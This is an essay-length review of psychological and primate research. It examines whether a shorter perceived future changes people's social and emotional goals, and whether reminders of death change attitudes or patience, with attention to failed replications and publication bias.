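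This new ranking of goals leads people to spend more time with those close to them and less with acquaintances. It also leads them to focus more on positive material than on negative material and to remember it better, which psychologists call the positivity effect. According to the theory, pursuing emotional goals makes people feel better, which would explain why older people tend to report good emotional lives despite worse health.

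According to Carstensen's theory, these changes depend on how much time people think they have left, and age matters only because older people usually think they have less. If so, the changes should be gradual, and a person who came to expect a longer life should go back to exploring. Liao and Carstensen report that people's social networks shrink gradually, with the steepest losses in their thirties and forties, long before many of their friends have died.

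But the timing fits the theory poorly. Liao and Carstensen also report that people begin to see their future possibilities as limited at about 50, and that the sense of time running out becomes stronger around 60. If so, social networks shrink fastest before people feel short of time. Young children and demanding jobs could explain those earlier losses just as well, since both leave less time for acquaintances. Even if a slight sense of limits might be enough to start the shrinking, the shrinking should speed up after 50, when that sense grows.

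### Choosing company under an imagined future

In the best-known test of the theory, people imagine that they have some free time and choose whether to spend it with a member of their immediate family, an author whose book they have just read, or a recent acquaintance with whom they seem to have a lot in common. Only the relative is familiar. Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, found that older people in both the United States and Hong Kong preferred familiar company and that younger people did not.

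The researchers then varied how much time participants imagined having. When participants imagined that they would soon move far away, young and old alike preferred familiar company. When they instead imagined that their doctor had told them about a medical advance that would let them live 20 years longer than expected, older people no longer preferred familiar company.

This experiment comes closer than any other on the theory to testing what a longer life would do to people's goals. Twenty extra years would nearly triple the time left to a 75-year-old who expects to live another 11 years, but would add only about a third for a 25-year-old who expects another 55. It makes sense, then, that the extra years affected older people's choices.

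The experiment measured only one choice about imagined company, minutes after participants had heard about an imaginary treatment. Nobody had to give up real time with family to meet someone new. Older participants may also have imagined being healthier and more energetic, in which case their choice could reflect having the energy to meet new people as much as having the time to get to know them. They lost their preference for familiar company but did not come to prefer strangers, which made them more like the young participants, who had no clear preference for familiar company. Participants also still expected to die, only later, so the result may not apply to a life without end.

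Fung and colleagues studied a real ending, Britain's 1997 handover of Hong Kong to China, which many residents saw as the end of an era. They found that one year before the handover, only older people preferred familiar company. Two months before it, young people did too, but a year afterwards only older people still did.

Residents did not expect to die because of the handover, so the shift does not seem to depend on thoughts of death. Someone who could not die would still face such endings whenever she moved house, changed jobs or lost a friend. But the handover also brought uncertainty, and some families faced being separated by emigration. Young people might have turned to their relatives because they were worried or expected to miss them, rather than because time in general felt short.

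Carstensen and Helene Fung later tested preferences for advertisements, a choice that doesn't involve missing relatives. Liao and Carstensen report that older people preferred slogans about emotionally meaningful things to slogans about exploration, and remembered the emotional ones better. When the researchers led people to feel they had more time ahead, old and young no longer differed in how much they liked the emotional slogans.

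### New goals or new payoffs?

People with little time left may prefer old friends even if their goals have not changed. Suppose an evening with an old friend is worth 10 points to a woman. An evening with a new acquaintance is worth only 4, but he has a one-in-five chance of becoming a friend whose company is worth 3 points a year for the rest of her life. If she expects to live another 20 years, meeting him is worth 4 + 0.2 × 60, or 16 points, so she should meet him. If she expects to live another five, meeting him is worth 4 + 0.2 × 15, or 7 points, so she should see her old friend. She wants the same things in both cases and has no time preference.

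The same reasoning explained why children stayed in school longer when they could expect longer lives. It also explains most of the experiments on choosing whom to spend time with, because a new acquaintance is an investment and a short future leaves less time to benefit from it. Carstensen might reply that this is what she means by a change in goals, since time determines which goals are worth pursuing. To find a deeper change, we have to look at choices in which neither option is an investment.

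Feeling that little time is left seems to change which pleasant feelings people want. Jiang and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned participants to a limited or an expanded sense of time. Those given a limited sense of time valued calm and other quiet, pleasant states more. People enjoy both calm and excitement as they feel them, so having less time for investments to pay off does not obviously explain this result.

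Some evidence also comes from the goals people write down. Liao and Carstensen describe an experiment by Chu, Grühn and Holland in which people listed things they wanted to do before they died. When the researchers drew attention to the end of life, people of all ages listed more emotionally meaningful goals than goals about gaining knowledge, and the difference was larger among older people. But goals about developing one's own identity made up a very large share of the lists whether time seemed short or long.

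*Limited time horizons lead to the positivity effect in attention* (2024) tested the part of the theory about attention. The researchers recruited 31 people aged 75 to 93 and 92 people aged 18 to 23. They led 40 of the young people to feel that they had less time left to live, and the other 52 were a control group. Everyone then did a dot-probe task, in which pictures appear briefly on a screen and a dot replaces one of them. People respond faster when the dot appears where they were already looking, so researchers can infer from reaction times which picture attracted their attention.

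The old people and the young people with limited time attended more to positive pictures than to negative ones, but the control group did not. The bias appeared when the pictures stayed on screen for half a second, and it was no stronger when they stayed for a full second. It was also unrelated to how people felt during the task.

This experiment is good evidence that perceived time affects attention, though the groups were small. But it is a problem for the theory's explanation of the positivity effect, that people look at pleasant things to feel better. A bias that appears within half a second looks more like a habit than an effort to improve one's mood, and it did not improve anyone's mood here. Such a habit could still affect mood over months, but a short laboratory task cannot show that.

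### When illness shortens the future

Studying seriously ill younger people can separate the effect of having little time left from the effect of age, without asking participants to imagine a shorter future. Carstensen and a colleague compared younger men who had HIV with healthy men. *Socio-Emotional Selectivity in Patients With Severe Chronic or Life-Threatening Conditions* (Ingwald, Mussehl and Gaschler, 2026) reports that men with symptoms who felt that their lives were in danger had social preferences like those of old people. It also reports that infected men without symptoms had preferences like those of healthy men and were more interested in knowledge and the future.

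The men without symptoms are an important comparison because they had the same infection. The theory would explain the result by the possibility that they did not yet feel their time was short. But the symptoms themselves could also have made the difference, because a man who is often tired or in pain has less energy for strangers and more need of people who will look after him.

Ingwald and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, most of them about people with cancer or Alzheimer's disease, and concluded that the findings consistently supported the theory. The evidence is weaker than that suggests. Six studies mainly examined whether patients with more social support had less distress or better well-being. They often did, but support also helps people with many years left, so this does not show whether having little time left changed anyone's goals. Only a few studies compared patients' preferences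 with other people's, and the reviewers found only indirect evidence that the differences arose from how much time people felt they had left.

In the most informative study in the review, Martin Pinquart and Rainer Silbereisen followed people who had just learned that they had cancer. These patients preferred familiar company more than healthy people did, especially if they were young or middle-aged. Over the next six months, patients who thought their treatment was succeeding became more interested in widening their social networks. The theory predicts this change when people feel they have more time again, and it is harder to explain as a lasting effect of the shock of diagnosis. Patients who were recovering probably also felt stronger, so the study has the same weakness as the comparison of men with HIV.

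The results for Alzheimer's disease are more ambiguous. In one study, patients sorted cards showing different activities and clearly preferred the emotionally meaningful ones. Ingwald and colleagues argue that the disease shortens people's sense of the future by damaging their ability to imagine it and plan for it. But being unable to picture the future is different from believing that it is short. Someone who has trouble forming new memories also gains little from meeting strangers, however long she expects to live. If these patients favor familiar people without judging how much time they have left, the preference may not depend on that judgment.

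### Does a short future make people feel better?

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually measure future time perspective, a person's sense of how much time and opportunity remain. In the standard questionnaire, which Carstensen and Frieder Lang developed in 1996, people rate how much they agree with statements about the opportunities that await them and about time running out. Researchers often add the answers into a single score, as if someone who sees few opportunities must also feel short of time.

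Strough, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, in *Hour Glass Half Full or Half Empty?*, found that two separate scores fitted the answers of 3,933 Americans aged 18 to 93 better than one. One score measured people's focus on future opportunities and the other their focus on limited time. Through middle age, people focused more on their opportunities than on their limited time. Separate scores let researchers distinguish a healthy woman of 80 who has little time left but many plans from a man of 30 who has plenty of time but sees no opportunities.

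But the two scores might also result from the wording. The statements about opportunities are positive and those about limits are negative, and some people agree more readily with one kind than the other. Grühn and Knight (2022), in *The Dimensionality of Future Time Perspective*, gave 1,421 adults versions of the statements with the wording reversed. They concluded that the scores mainly reflected whether a statement was positive or negative, not whether it was about opportunities or time.

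People's views of old age also affect their answers to the questionnaire. In five studies that Liao and Carstensen describe, Barber and Tan found that older people with negative views of aging saw their own future as more limited. When the researchers changed those views, older people rated their opportunities differently, but their sense of how much time they had did not always change. A low score can therefore mean that someone is gloomy about being old, which makes any link between low scores and low mood hard to interpret.

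The COVID-19 pandemic tested the theory because it threatened older people most. *Age Differences in Emotion and Coping During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Mikels, Young and Minton, 2021) compared 176 older adults with 181 younger ones and found that the older group still had fewer negative emotions. If older people feel better because their future is shorter, those who saw their future as most limited should have felt best.

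*Limited Future Time Perspective Is Associated With Lower Emotional Well-Being* (Shavit, Barnes and Carstensen, 2022) reports a survey of 1,101 Americans aged 18 to 98, including 156 residents of assisted living facilities, early in the pandemic. Participants rated how often and how strongly they felt 29 emotions. Older people tended to feel better, as usual. But at every age, people who saw their future as more limited felt worse, contrary to what the researchers had predicted.

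Shavit, Barnes and Carstensen also found that older people's sense of limited time reduced their advantage over younger people in well-being. If that sense had caused the advantage, old and young people who saw their futures as equally long should have had similar well-being scores. In the survey, the gap between such people was wider than the overall gap. To use invented numbers, it was as if a gap of 5 points had grown to 8. Something else was making older people feel better, despite their sense of limited time.

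During the pandemic, people who felt that their future was limited might have been ill, isolated or afraid of infection. But studies in more ordinary conditions have also failed to support the theory on this point. Chu and Carstensen (2022) acknowledge in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* that in several studies, feeling that the future was limited was not associated with better well-being or a stronger positivity effect, and that in some it was associated with worse well-being. The theory also failed to predict how patient older people are with money.

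In *What's time got to do with it?* (2024), Carstensen and her colleagues argue in reply that the questionnaires miss an important part of the theory, that people value their remaining time more as it becomes scarce. Someone might agree that time is running out because she savors every day or because she dreads the end, and the old questionnaire would give her the same score either way. To tell the two apart, the team developed a new questionnaire, the Appreciation of Remaining Time scale.

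The distinction is reasonable, and it could explain why a pandemic made limited time feel like a threat. But the new scale makes the theory easier to confirm. People who say they appreciate their time are already expressing a positive feeling, so we should expect them to report better moods too. A stronger test would randomly assign some people to feel that their future is short, then measure whether they came to appreciate their time more and whether their mood improved as a result. In the dot-probe experiment, making the future seem shorter changed where young people looked, but this bias was unrelated to how they felt.

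So the claim about happiness is the weakest part of the theory, but the claim about goals does not depend on it. For example, a woman who thinks she has a year to live might want to spend it with her children and still be unhappy.

### Old monkeys and chimpanzees

If people become choosier about company only because they know their time is limited, animals without that knowledge should not become choosier as they age. Other primates' bodies age much as ours do, but there is no evidence that these animals are aware of having a limited future, according to *Older Barbary macaques show limited capacity for self-regulation* (Rathke, Mundry and Fischer, 2022).

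Siracusa, Negron-Del Valle and colleagues (2022), in *Within-individual changes reveal increasing social selectivity with age in rhesus macaques*, studied 204 females aged 10 to 28 on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico with no predators, where staff feed the monkeys. The data cover eight years, with an average of 2.8 years per female. Siracusa and colleagues compared each monkey with herself at different ages so they would not mistake the early death of sociable monkeys for a change in behavior.

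The researchers estimated that a typical female would lose 44 percent of her grooming partners over eight years. The estimate is imprecise, because the confidence interval only just excludes zero. The time she spent grooming did not clearly change, and the share of relatives among her partners more than doubled, even after the researchers accounted for the offspring she had added to the group. Older females were also especially likely to keep partners they had strong ties with.

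The aging females seem to have caused the change themselves. Low-ranking females approached 51 percent fewer monkeys over eight years and high-ranking ones 15 percent fewer, but about as many monkeys approached them as before. The deaths of companions did not explain the change, since a female whose companions had died spent time near more monkeys the following year. The change was about as fast between the ages of 12 and 18 as between 20 and 28, so it was not confined to the last years of life.

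The pattern in older macaques looks very much like what Carstensen describes in people, but Siracusa and colleagues offer several explanations that require no awareness of time. Older macaques have weaker immune systems, so they may do better to avoid infection by meeting fewer others. They may have less energy, or a greater risk of serious injury in a fight. Or they may have learned who their best partners are by trying many companions when they were young, and so no longer need to look for new ones.

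Sadoughi, Mundry and colleagues (2024), in *Social network shrinking is explained by active and passive effects*, found a different pattern in wild Assamese macaques in Thailand, which have to find their own food and avoid predators. They watched 61 females for 13,270 hours. They estimated that as a female aged from 11 to 19, her chance of grooming any particular female would fall by 61 percent, but the total time she spent grooming others would also fall, by 48 percent. She would still approach her preferred partners more often than the rest, but this preference would not grow stronger with age.

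The wild females were therefore withdrawing from company in general, even though other monkeys approached them more often as they aged and groomed them for about as long in total. Fewer monkeys did this grooming, however. A female who must travel and feed herself every day may have little energy left for grooming anyone, while one with a reliable supply of food can keep grooming her favorites. The studies also measured selectivity differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

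The evidence from chimpanzees is closer to the human pattern. In *Social selectivity in aging wild chimpanzees* (2020), Rosati, Hagberg and colleagues used two decades of observations from Kibale National Park in Uganda to test whether the change requires thinking about one's future. *Study: Older chimpanzees, like humans, favor a few close friends* (Axios, 2020) reports that they examined 21 males aged 15 to 58 and classified each relationship as a mutual friendship, a one-sided friendship or no friendship. Older males had more mutual friendships and fewer one-sided ones. *Aging chimps show social selectivity* (Harvard Gazette, 2020) reports that older males also spent more time alone, and that their interactions became less negative and more positive.

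*Age-related change in adult chimpanzee social network integration* (Thompson González, Machanda and colleagues, 2021) studied 16 males and 22 females from the same community. Older males received less grooming from other males than they had in middle age, but they remained well connected because their partners had many partners of their own. Females spent less time grooming as they aged, counting partners of both sexes together. Unlike the rhesus macaques, the male chimpanzees did not reduce their number of grooming partners, but they seem to have given more attention to their most valuable relationships.

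Old male chimpanzees could benefit from close friendships without sensing that little time is left. Thompson González and colleagues note that old males keep fathering offspring well past their physical prime, perhaps with the help of allies. A male who can no longer win fights alone needs friends who will support him. He also has less to gain by threatening others, which could explain why his interactions become more positive.

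Rathke and colleagues looked for something like the positivity effect in Barbary macaques that live in a park in France. They recorded signals between monkeys, then showed 45 monkeys photographs of strangers with threatening or neutral faces. Older monkeys made fewer friendly gestures, such as smacking their lips. But they were no more likely than younger ones to ignore a threat, and they did not spend less time looking at the threatening faces. The monkeys may not have been able to read expressions in photographs, but the researchers think this is unlikely because rhesus macaques responded differently to different faces in a similar experiment.

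In Barbary macaques, social behavior changed with age, but attention to threats did not. If further studies confirm this, changes in company and the positivity effect may have different causes. Other monkeys also contributed to the change in company, since females responded to 83 percent of signals from the youngest monkeys but only 57 percent of those from old ones.

### Why similar behavior can have different causes

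The studies of monkeys and chimpanzees show that an animal can become choosier with age without knowing that it will die, but they don't rule out that this knowledge affects people. A circle of companions can shrink for many reasons, and this also happens in animals much less like us. Woodman, Gokcekus and colleagues (2024), in *The ecology of ageing in wild societies*, cite similar changes in marmots, red deer, killer whales and common terns. Old red deer have fewer companions, perhaps because they keep to smaller areas where fewer deer live. Old marmots are approached less often by other marmots.

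People and chimpanzees could have inherited a common tendency to change their relationships with age, but the differences between the two macaque species show that the pattern can vary widely even among close relatives. Most of the human studies also measured whom people said they would like to see, while the animal studies measured who groomed or approached whom. An observer who only counted an old woman's visitors could not tell whether she wanted to see fewer people or saw fewer than she would like because she had trouble walking.

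Learning could make an animal or a person choosier about partners even without aging or death. Suppose a monkey tries one new partner each season and keeps the best three so far. If partners turn up in random order, the *n*th partner has a 3/*n* chance of ranking among the best three, which is 30 percent for the tenth partner and 10 percent for the thirtieth. So the monkey gains less and less from trying strangers, however long it will live.

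Learning and physical decline cannot explain the experiments with people, though. Imagining 20 extra years of life does not make a participant stronger or less experienced, yet older participants who did so chose differently on average. Perceived time therefore does seem to affect people's choices. How much of the everyday difference between old and young comes from it is unclear, because imagining a life-extending treatment may affect a hypothetical choice more strongly than people's actual expectations about their remaining time affect their friendships.

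Whether a person who never aged would also lose acquaintances depends on why other people lose them. If the cause is failing strength, she would keep hers. If the cause is that the future feels short, the result would depend on how long she expected to live. If the cause is that people have already found those they like best, her circle would shrink too, unless those people died or changed and she had to look for new ones.

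## Does being reminded of death change what people want?

A brief reminder of death seems to have little or no effect on what people want. Researchers have reported in hundreds of published experiments that such reminders make people defend their country or culture more strongly, but the effect did not appear in the largest attempt to replicate it. The evidence that thoughts of death make people more patient comes mainly from one small experiment, whose result another team could not reproduce.

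Asking people to imagine living 20 years longer changed how much time they thought they had. A reminder of death only draws attention to dying, without changing that estimate. Reminders are therefore a direct way to test whether awareness of death affects preferences apart from any calculation of how long one is likely to live.

### From Becker to terror management theory

The theory behind most of this research began with the anthropologist Ernest Becker. In *The Denial of Death* (1973), he argued that people cope with knowing they will die by devoting themselves to something that will outlast them. A woman who serves her country or her church can feel that part of her will survive in it. Psychologists call this symbolic immortality, as opposed to the literal immortality of an afterlife.

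The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed Becker's idea into terror management theory in the 1980s. Many of their colleagues disliked it. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Mortal Motivation* (2015), Greenberg recalls that at least half the audience at one talk left before Solomon had explained the full theory.

According to the theory, people want to stay alive, as other animals do, but know that they will die. Two things keep this knowledge from terrifying them: a cultural worldview, which gives life meaning and sets standards for living well, and self-esteem, which is the feeling of meeting those standards. If these do hold back anxiety about death, a reminder of death should make people need them more. People should then think better of those who support their worldview and worse of those who attack it, a reaction researchers call worldview defense.

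While people are consciously thinking about death, they are supposed to push the thought away or tell themselves that they are healthy. On this account, they turn to their culture or self-esteem only later, when the thought has returned just outside awareness. Experimenters therefore often wait a few minutes after the reminder before they measure anything.

### The standard experiment

In the usual experiment, researchers randomly choose some participants to write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them when they die. The others answer the same questions about dental pain, which is unpleasant but not deadly. Everyone spends a few minutes on an unrelated task, then reads one essay that praises their country and one that criticizes it, and rates both essays and their writers.

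For each person, the researchers subtract the rating of the critic from the rating of the patriot. Suppose people who wrote about dental pain give the patriot 6 points and the critic 4 on average, while people who wrote about death give them 7 and 3. The reminder of death would then have widened the gap from 2 points to 4.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) cites a 2010 meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.82, which is unusually large. If that were right, a random person who had written about death would defend her worldview more strongly than a random member of the control group about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no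 effect.

Even a real effect on these ratings might have nothing to do with culture. Sætrevik and Sjåstad point out that threats can make people hostile to outsiders, and a critic of one's country may seem like an outsider. So they also gave 101 Norwegian students two essays about how Norway should respond to terrorism, one patriotic and one defending democratic rights. If thoughts of death make people cling to their culture, a reminder of death should have made the students like the essay on democratic rights more, even though it attacked nobody. The reminder did not make them favor either essay more, or change how they would share a hypothetical lottery prize with relatives and strangers. A second experiment with 784 Americans also found no effect on patriotism.

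### Many Labs 4

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019), the largest test of worldview defense, was designed to find out whether replications succeed more often when the original researchers help. It repeated a 1994 experiment by Greenberg, Pyszczynski, Solomon and others, this time with 2,220 people at 21 American laboratories. In the original, Americans who thought about their own death preferred a pro-American writer to an anti-American one more strongly than those who thought about watching television.

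Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) randomly assigned about half the laboratories to design their own version without expert advice. The rest followed a procedure the team had developed with several of the original researchers. Neither group found the effect. The final estimate, published in 2022, was 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Even the top of that range is about a fifth of the average in the 2010 meta-analysis.

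Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski replied in 2020 that Klein and colleagues had not followed their preregistered plan. They read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each condition, or 80 per laboratory, and several laboratories had fewer. When they left those laboratories out, they found a significant effect. The original researchers had advised that the effect might appear only among white, American-born participants, or only among those who also identified strongly with the United States, since someone who cares little about her country has no reason to defend it when she thinks about death.

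Holding researchers to their own plan is fair, but a laboratory's size should not change how its participants feel about death. Small laboratories give less precise results, so a meta-analysis already gives them less weight. If the effect appears only when the analysis leaves them out, chance is a likely explanation.

Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues tested how much such choices matter in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*. They calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, a Bayes factor of 10 in favor of no effect means the results were ten times as likely if reminders of death do nothing as if they have the same positive effect in every laboratory.

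| Participants included | Number | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratories, everyone | 2,211 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10 for no effect |
| All laboratories, white and US-born | 983 | −0.04 (−0.20 to 0.12) | 14 for no effect |
| All laboratories, also strongly American in identity | 272 | 0.05 (−0.22 to 0.32) | 2.8 for no effect |
| Chatard's choice of laboratories, everyone | 699 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.2 for no effect |
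| Chatard's choice, white and US-born | 378 | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39) | 1.1 for an effect |
| Chatard's choice, also strongly American in identity | 225 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 1.3 for an effect |

Chatard's choices leave too few people to support either side. The 983 white, American-born participants provide a better test of the objection about who took part, and they showed no sign of the effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues also ran the analysis with all 45 distinct combinations of exclusions that either side had proposed or that seemed reasonable, and only two favored an effect, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7.

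These Bayes factors depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hoogeveen and colleagues assumed a small to medium one. Data that count against an effect of 0.4 may be only weak evidence against one of 0.1. When they varied their assumptions, 12 of 180 analyses favored an effect over no effect, mostly when they expected a small one. So the results are strong evidence against the large effect reported in the older literature, but much weaker evidence against a very small one.

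The timing may also have mattered. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election as president, and at least one of the original researchers said that they would not have run the study then. Americans might already have been thinking about their country so much that a reminder of death made no further difference. This would not explain the result of the Norwegian experiment, which took place in 2015, and it does not obviously explain the failed replications in *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023), whose pooled results did not differ significantly from zero.

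### Can a writing task bring death to mind?

Reminders of death might fail to change attitudes because the writing task does not make people think about death. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 3,400 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries, repeating a 2012 experiment by David Trafimow and Jamie Hughes.

The students wrote about their own death or about dental pain. Some then went straight to a word task, while others first read a news article about a renovated hotel. In one version of the task, they filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which could become words related to death. For example, COFF_ _ could become "coffee" or "coffin", and SK_ _L could become "skill" or "skull".

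Students who had written about death completed, on average, 0.17 more of these words in a death-related way (interval 0.06 to 0.29), or about one extra word for every six students. A second task, in which students made words from a set of letters, showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The writing task brings death to mind, but only slightly.

The delay had the opposite effect from what terror management researchers expected. Students who read the hotel article first produced 0.20 fewer death-related words than those who started at once. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* says that researchers added the assumption that people suppress thoughts of death, which then rebound, after the fact to explain why their effects appeared only after a delay. Rife and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure attitudes immediately. That might be more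 likely to produce the effects the theory predicts, but its defenders would then have to explain why so many earlier studies found effects after a delay.

The researchers did not measure any attitudes, so the experiment does not show that people defend their worldview. Writing about almost any subject should make related words come to mind more easily. Someone who has just described a day at sea, for example, is probably more likely to complete _OAT as "boat" than as "coat". Thinking of death-related words after writing about death is therefore not evidence that people need protection from the thought of it. For terror management theory to be right, thoughts of death must also lead people to defend their culture, and Many Labs 4 found little sign of that.

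Rife and colleagues suggest that the two projects could be reconciled if the theory is correct but the writing task is too weak to trigger the defense. That is possible, but most of the published evidence for the theory comes from the same task. If it is too weak to produce the effect in thousands of people, it is hard to see how it produced a large one in groups of about 30.

### What more than 800 studies add up to

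*Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed between 643 and 825 studies of reminders of death. Its main concern was publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results and leave out the rest.

Publication bias can greatly inflate an average effect. The typical study had about 28 people in each group. With groups that small, a difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if it is at least about 0.54 standard deviations. If journals published only significant results in the predicted direction, the published average would be above 0.54 even if the true effect were zero. The average of 0.82 in the 2010 meta-analysis is therefore much weaker evidence for a real effect than it would otherwise be.

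Methods that try to correct for unpublished studies give different results. A selection model, which estimates how likely a study was to be published given its result and adjusts the average accordingly, gave an effect of 0.36. Another method checks whether smaller studies report larger effects and extends the trend to an imaginary study with no sampling error. It put the effect between −0.20 and −0.03, which would mean that reminders of death do nothing or slightly weaken people's defenses.

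Chen and colleagues also estimated the studies' statistical power, the chance that a study finds a significant result. If researchers exactly repeated the studies that had found significant results, they could expect only 19 to 25 percent of the repeats to succeed. For all studies, including unpublished ones, the estimate was 8 percent.

They conclude that some of the studies probably tested real effects, but that most were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise researchers attempting new replications to follow expert guidance closely, recruit about 200 people for each group, and expect a correlation of 0.18 between the reminder and people's responses, equivalent to an effect of 0.36.

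The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks this is too generous. In *R.I.P Terror Management*, he argues that the significant results could all be false positives, meaning that they arose without any real effect. If *D* is the share of all studies that find a significant result, the largest possible share of false positives among the significant results is

(1/*D* − 1) × 0.05/0.95

Schimmack's own estimate of *D* is 11 percent, which allows up to 43 percent of the significant results to be false. But the confidence interval reaches down to 5 percent, the share of studies that would be significant by chance alone, and at that value the formula allows all the significant results to be false. *An Average Power Primer* (2026) uses the same literature to illustrate that even more than 800 significant results need not rule out the possibility that all of them are false.

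However, the data make it unlikely that every result is false. If all the significant results were flukes, no more than 5 percent of exact repeats should be significant again. The estimate is 19 percent, with an interval of 13 to 26 percent. Schimmack acknowledges that some of the studies may well have found real effects, although mistakes or fraud could also produce unusually strong results. His more damaging point is that nobody can tell which results are real, so a researcher who wants to know whether thoughts of death affect charity, for example, cannot learn much from this literature.

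In a later post, *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, Schimmack argues that the estimate of 0.36 comes from a coding error. When a study compares two groups, the test statistic *F* is the square of the test statistic *t*, so entering an *F* of 9 as a *t*, when the true *t* is 3, makes the effect look three times as large as it was. Schimmack says this happened in the data for the selection model but not in the data that Chen and colleagues used to estimate power. When he used the second set, his estimates of the average effect ranged from 0.05 to 0.17, depending on the method.

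If he is right, the recommended 200 people per group would be far too few. A study of that size would detect an effect of 0.36 about 95 percent of the time, but an effect of 0.12 only about 22 percent of the time. An effect that small would also be consistent with the Many Labs 4 estimate of 0.07, so both sources of evidence might then suggest that reminders of death have a very small effect, or none.

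Some defenders think the effect is larger in particular circumstances. For example, people reminded of death might become more generous if they had just been thinking about generosity, or more patriotic if they had just been thinking about their country. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, in *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, combined 64 estimates of how much such prior thoughts change the effect and found an average of 0.34. But when they corrected for bias in several ways, the results ranged from −0.36 to 0.15. Results for shopping are not much stronger. Arendsen, Brugman and colleagues (2025), in *Terror Management Theory in the Consumer Domain*, found an average effect of 0.21 in 70 studies of how reminders of death affect consumers.

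### Do thoughts of death make people patient?

Thoughts of death could make people less patient or more patient. Terror management theory makes no clear prediction, because it implies only that people will follow their culture's values more closely, and a culture may admire thrift or generous spending.

In *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting* (2015), Nicholas Kelley and Brandon Schmeichel asked 118 people to think about either death or dental pain, and then to choose between $50 immediately and larger sums in three months. People who thought about dental pain wanted $72.84 in three months to give up the immediate $50, while those who thought about death wanted $66.67.

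Both groups were very impatient. If each group kept discounting at the same rate for a whole year, $72.84 would imply a yearly discount rate of about 350 percent and $66.67 a rate of about 216 percent. If the reminder had only made people think they were more likely to die within three months, they should have asked for more money to wait, not less, so the effect, if it is real, must have another cause.

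But the effect may not be real. An experiment with 59 people in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.52 standard deviations, several times the likely effect of reminders on worldview defense. Tunney and Raybould repeated the experiment with 189 people and did not find the effect, but they could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.41 standard deviations or more. If reminders of death change patience by only 0.1 standard deviations, a study would need more than 3,000 people for the same 80 percent chance of detecting it.

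### Rich and poor childhoods

Reminders of death might have no average effect because they make some people more patient and others less. Suppose a reminder leads people who grew up poor to demand $5 more for waiting and people who grew up rich to demand $5 less. A study with equal numbers of both would find no average effect, even though everyone had reacted.

In a 2011 study by Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues, people who had grown up with less money became less patient and more willing to take risks after reading about a rise in deadly violence, while people from richer families became more patient and more cautious. The researchers explained this with life-history theory, according to which people who grow up in harsh conditions learn to take rewards early because they may not live to collect later ones.

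In *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards*, Gillian Pepper and colleagues (2017) tried to replicate the result three times, once with British students and twice with British people online. The effect of reading about death did not depend on childhood status in any of the experiments. Pepper and colleagues had rewritten the article to be believable to British readers, so it may have frightened people less than the original did. British and American people may also respond differently. But a theory about how human beings adapt to danger should not apply only to Americans, and three failures make the original finding doubtful.

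Even a successful replication would leave the role of childhood uncertain, because researchers can randomly assign people to read about death but not to grow up poor. People from poorer families may also have less money as adults, or live in places where an article about violence describes a real danger. Either could affect how they respond, regardless of what they learned as children.

### Evidence of an afterlife

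If people seek self-esteem because they know they will die, convincing them that they will survive death should reduce their need for it. Mark Dechesne and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Literal and Symbolic Immortality* by having people read an article arguing either that near-death experiences point to an afterlife or that they do not. The researchers then measured whether a reminder of death made people seek self-esteem, for example by accepting a flattering description of their own personality as accurate. The reminder had this effect only on people who had read that near-death experiences do not point to an afterlife.

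This experiment comes closer than any other in this literature to testing what people would want if they did not expect their lives to end. But its conclusion depends on an interaction, a difference between the reminder's effects in two groups, which is hard to detect because both effects are uncertain. If the reminder has its full effect in one group and none in the other, a study needs about four times as many people to detect the interaction as to detect the effect itself. For an effect of 0.36, that is about 970 people instead of 240, and for an effect of 0.12, it is nearly 9,000.

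The experiments also came from a period when social psychologists rarely preregistered their studies and mostly used small samples. The result may be correct, but it deserves no more confidence than other findings from that period, many of which later failed to replicate. If reminders of death barely affect people, evidence of an afterlife could reduce that effect only slightly.

Even if the result holds up, mood could be another explanation for it. News of an afterlife is comforting, and people in a good mood may have less need of flattery after an unpleasant task. To test this, researchers could give another group equally good news unrelated to death. They would also need to check whether the articles changed anyone's beliefs, since a single page is unlikely to convince a lifelong atheist that there is an afterlife.

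An afterlife is also different from a life that never ends. Someone who believes in heaven still expects to leave her children, her house and her unfinished work behind. She has as much reason as anyone to save for old age or make a will. So these experiments can test whether the fear of ceasing to exist drives people to seek self-esteem, but they cannot show how someone who expected to live forever would plan.

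### Reminders and lifelong knowledge

People in the control groups also know that they will die, so these experiments compare people who have just spent a few minutes thinking about death with people who have been thinking about dental pain. In the American laboratories that took part in Rife and colleagues' study, even students who wrote about dental pain completed nearly two of the six word fragments as death-related words such as "killed" and "grave". The experiment could measure only what a few minutes of writing about death added to this existing awareness.

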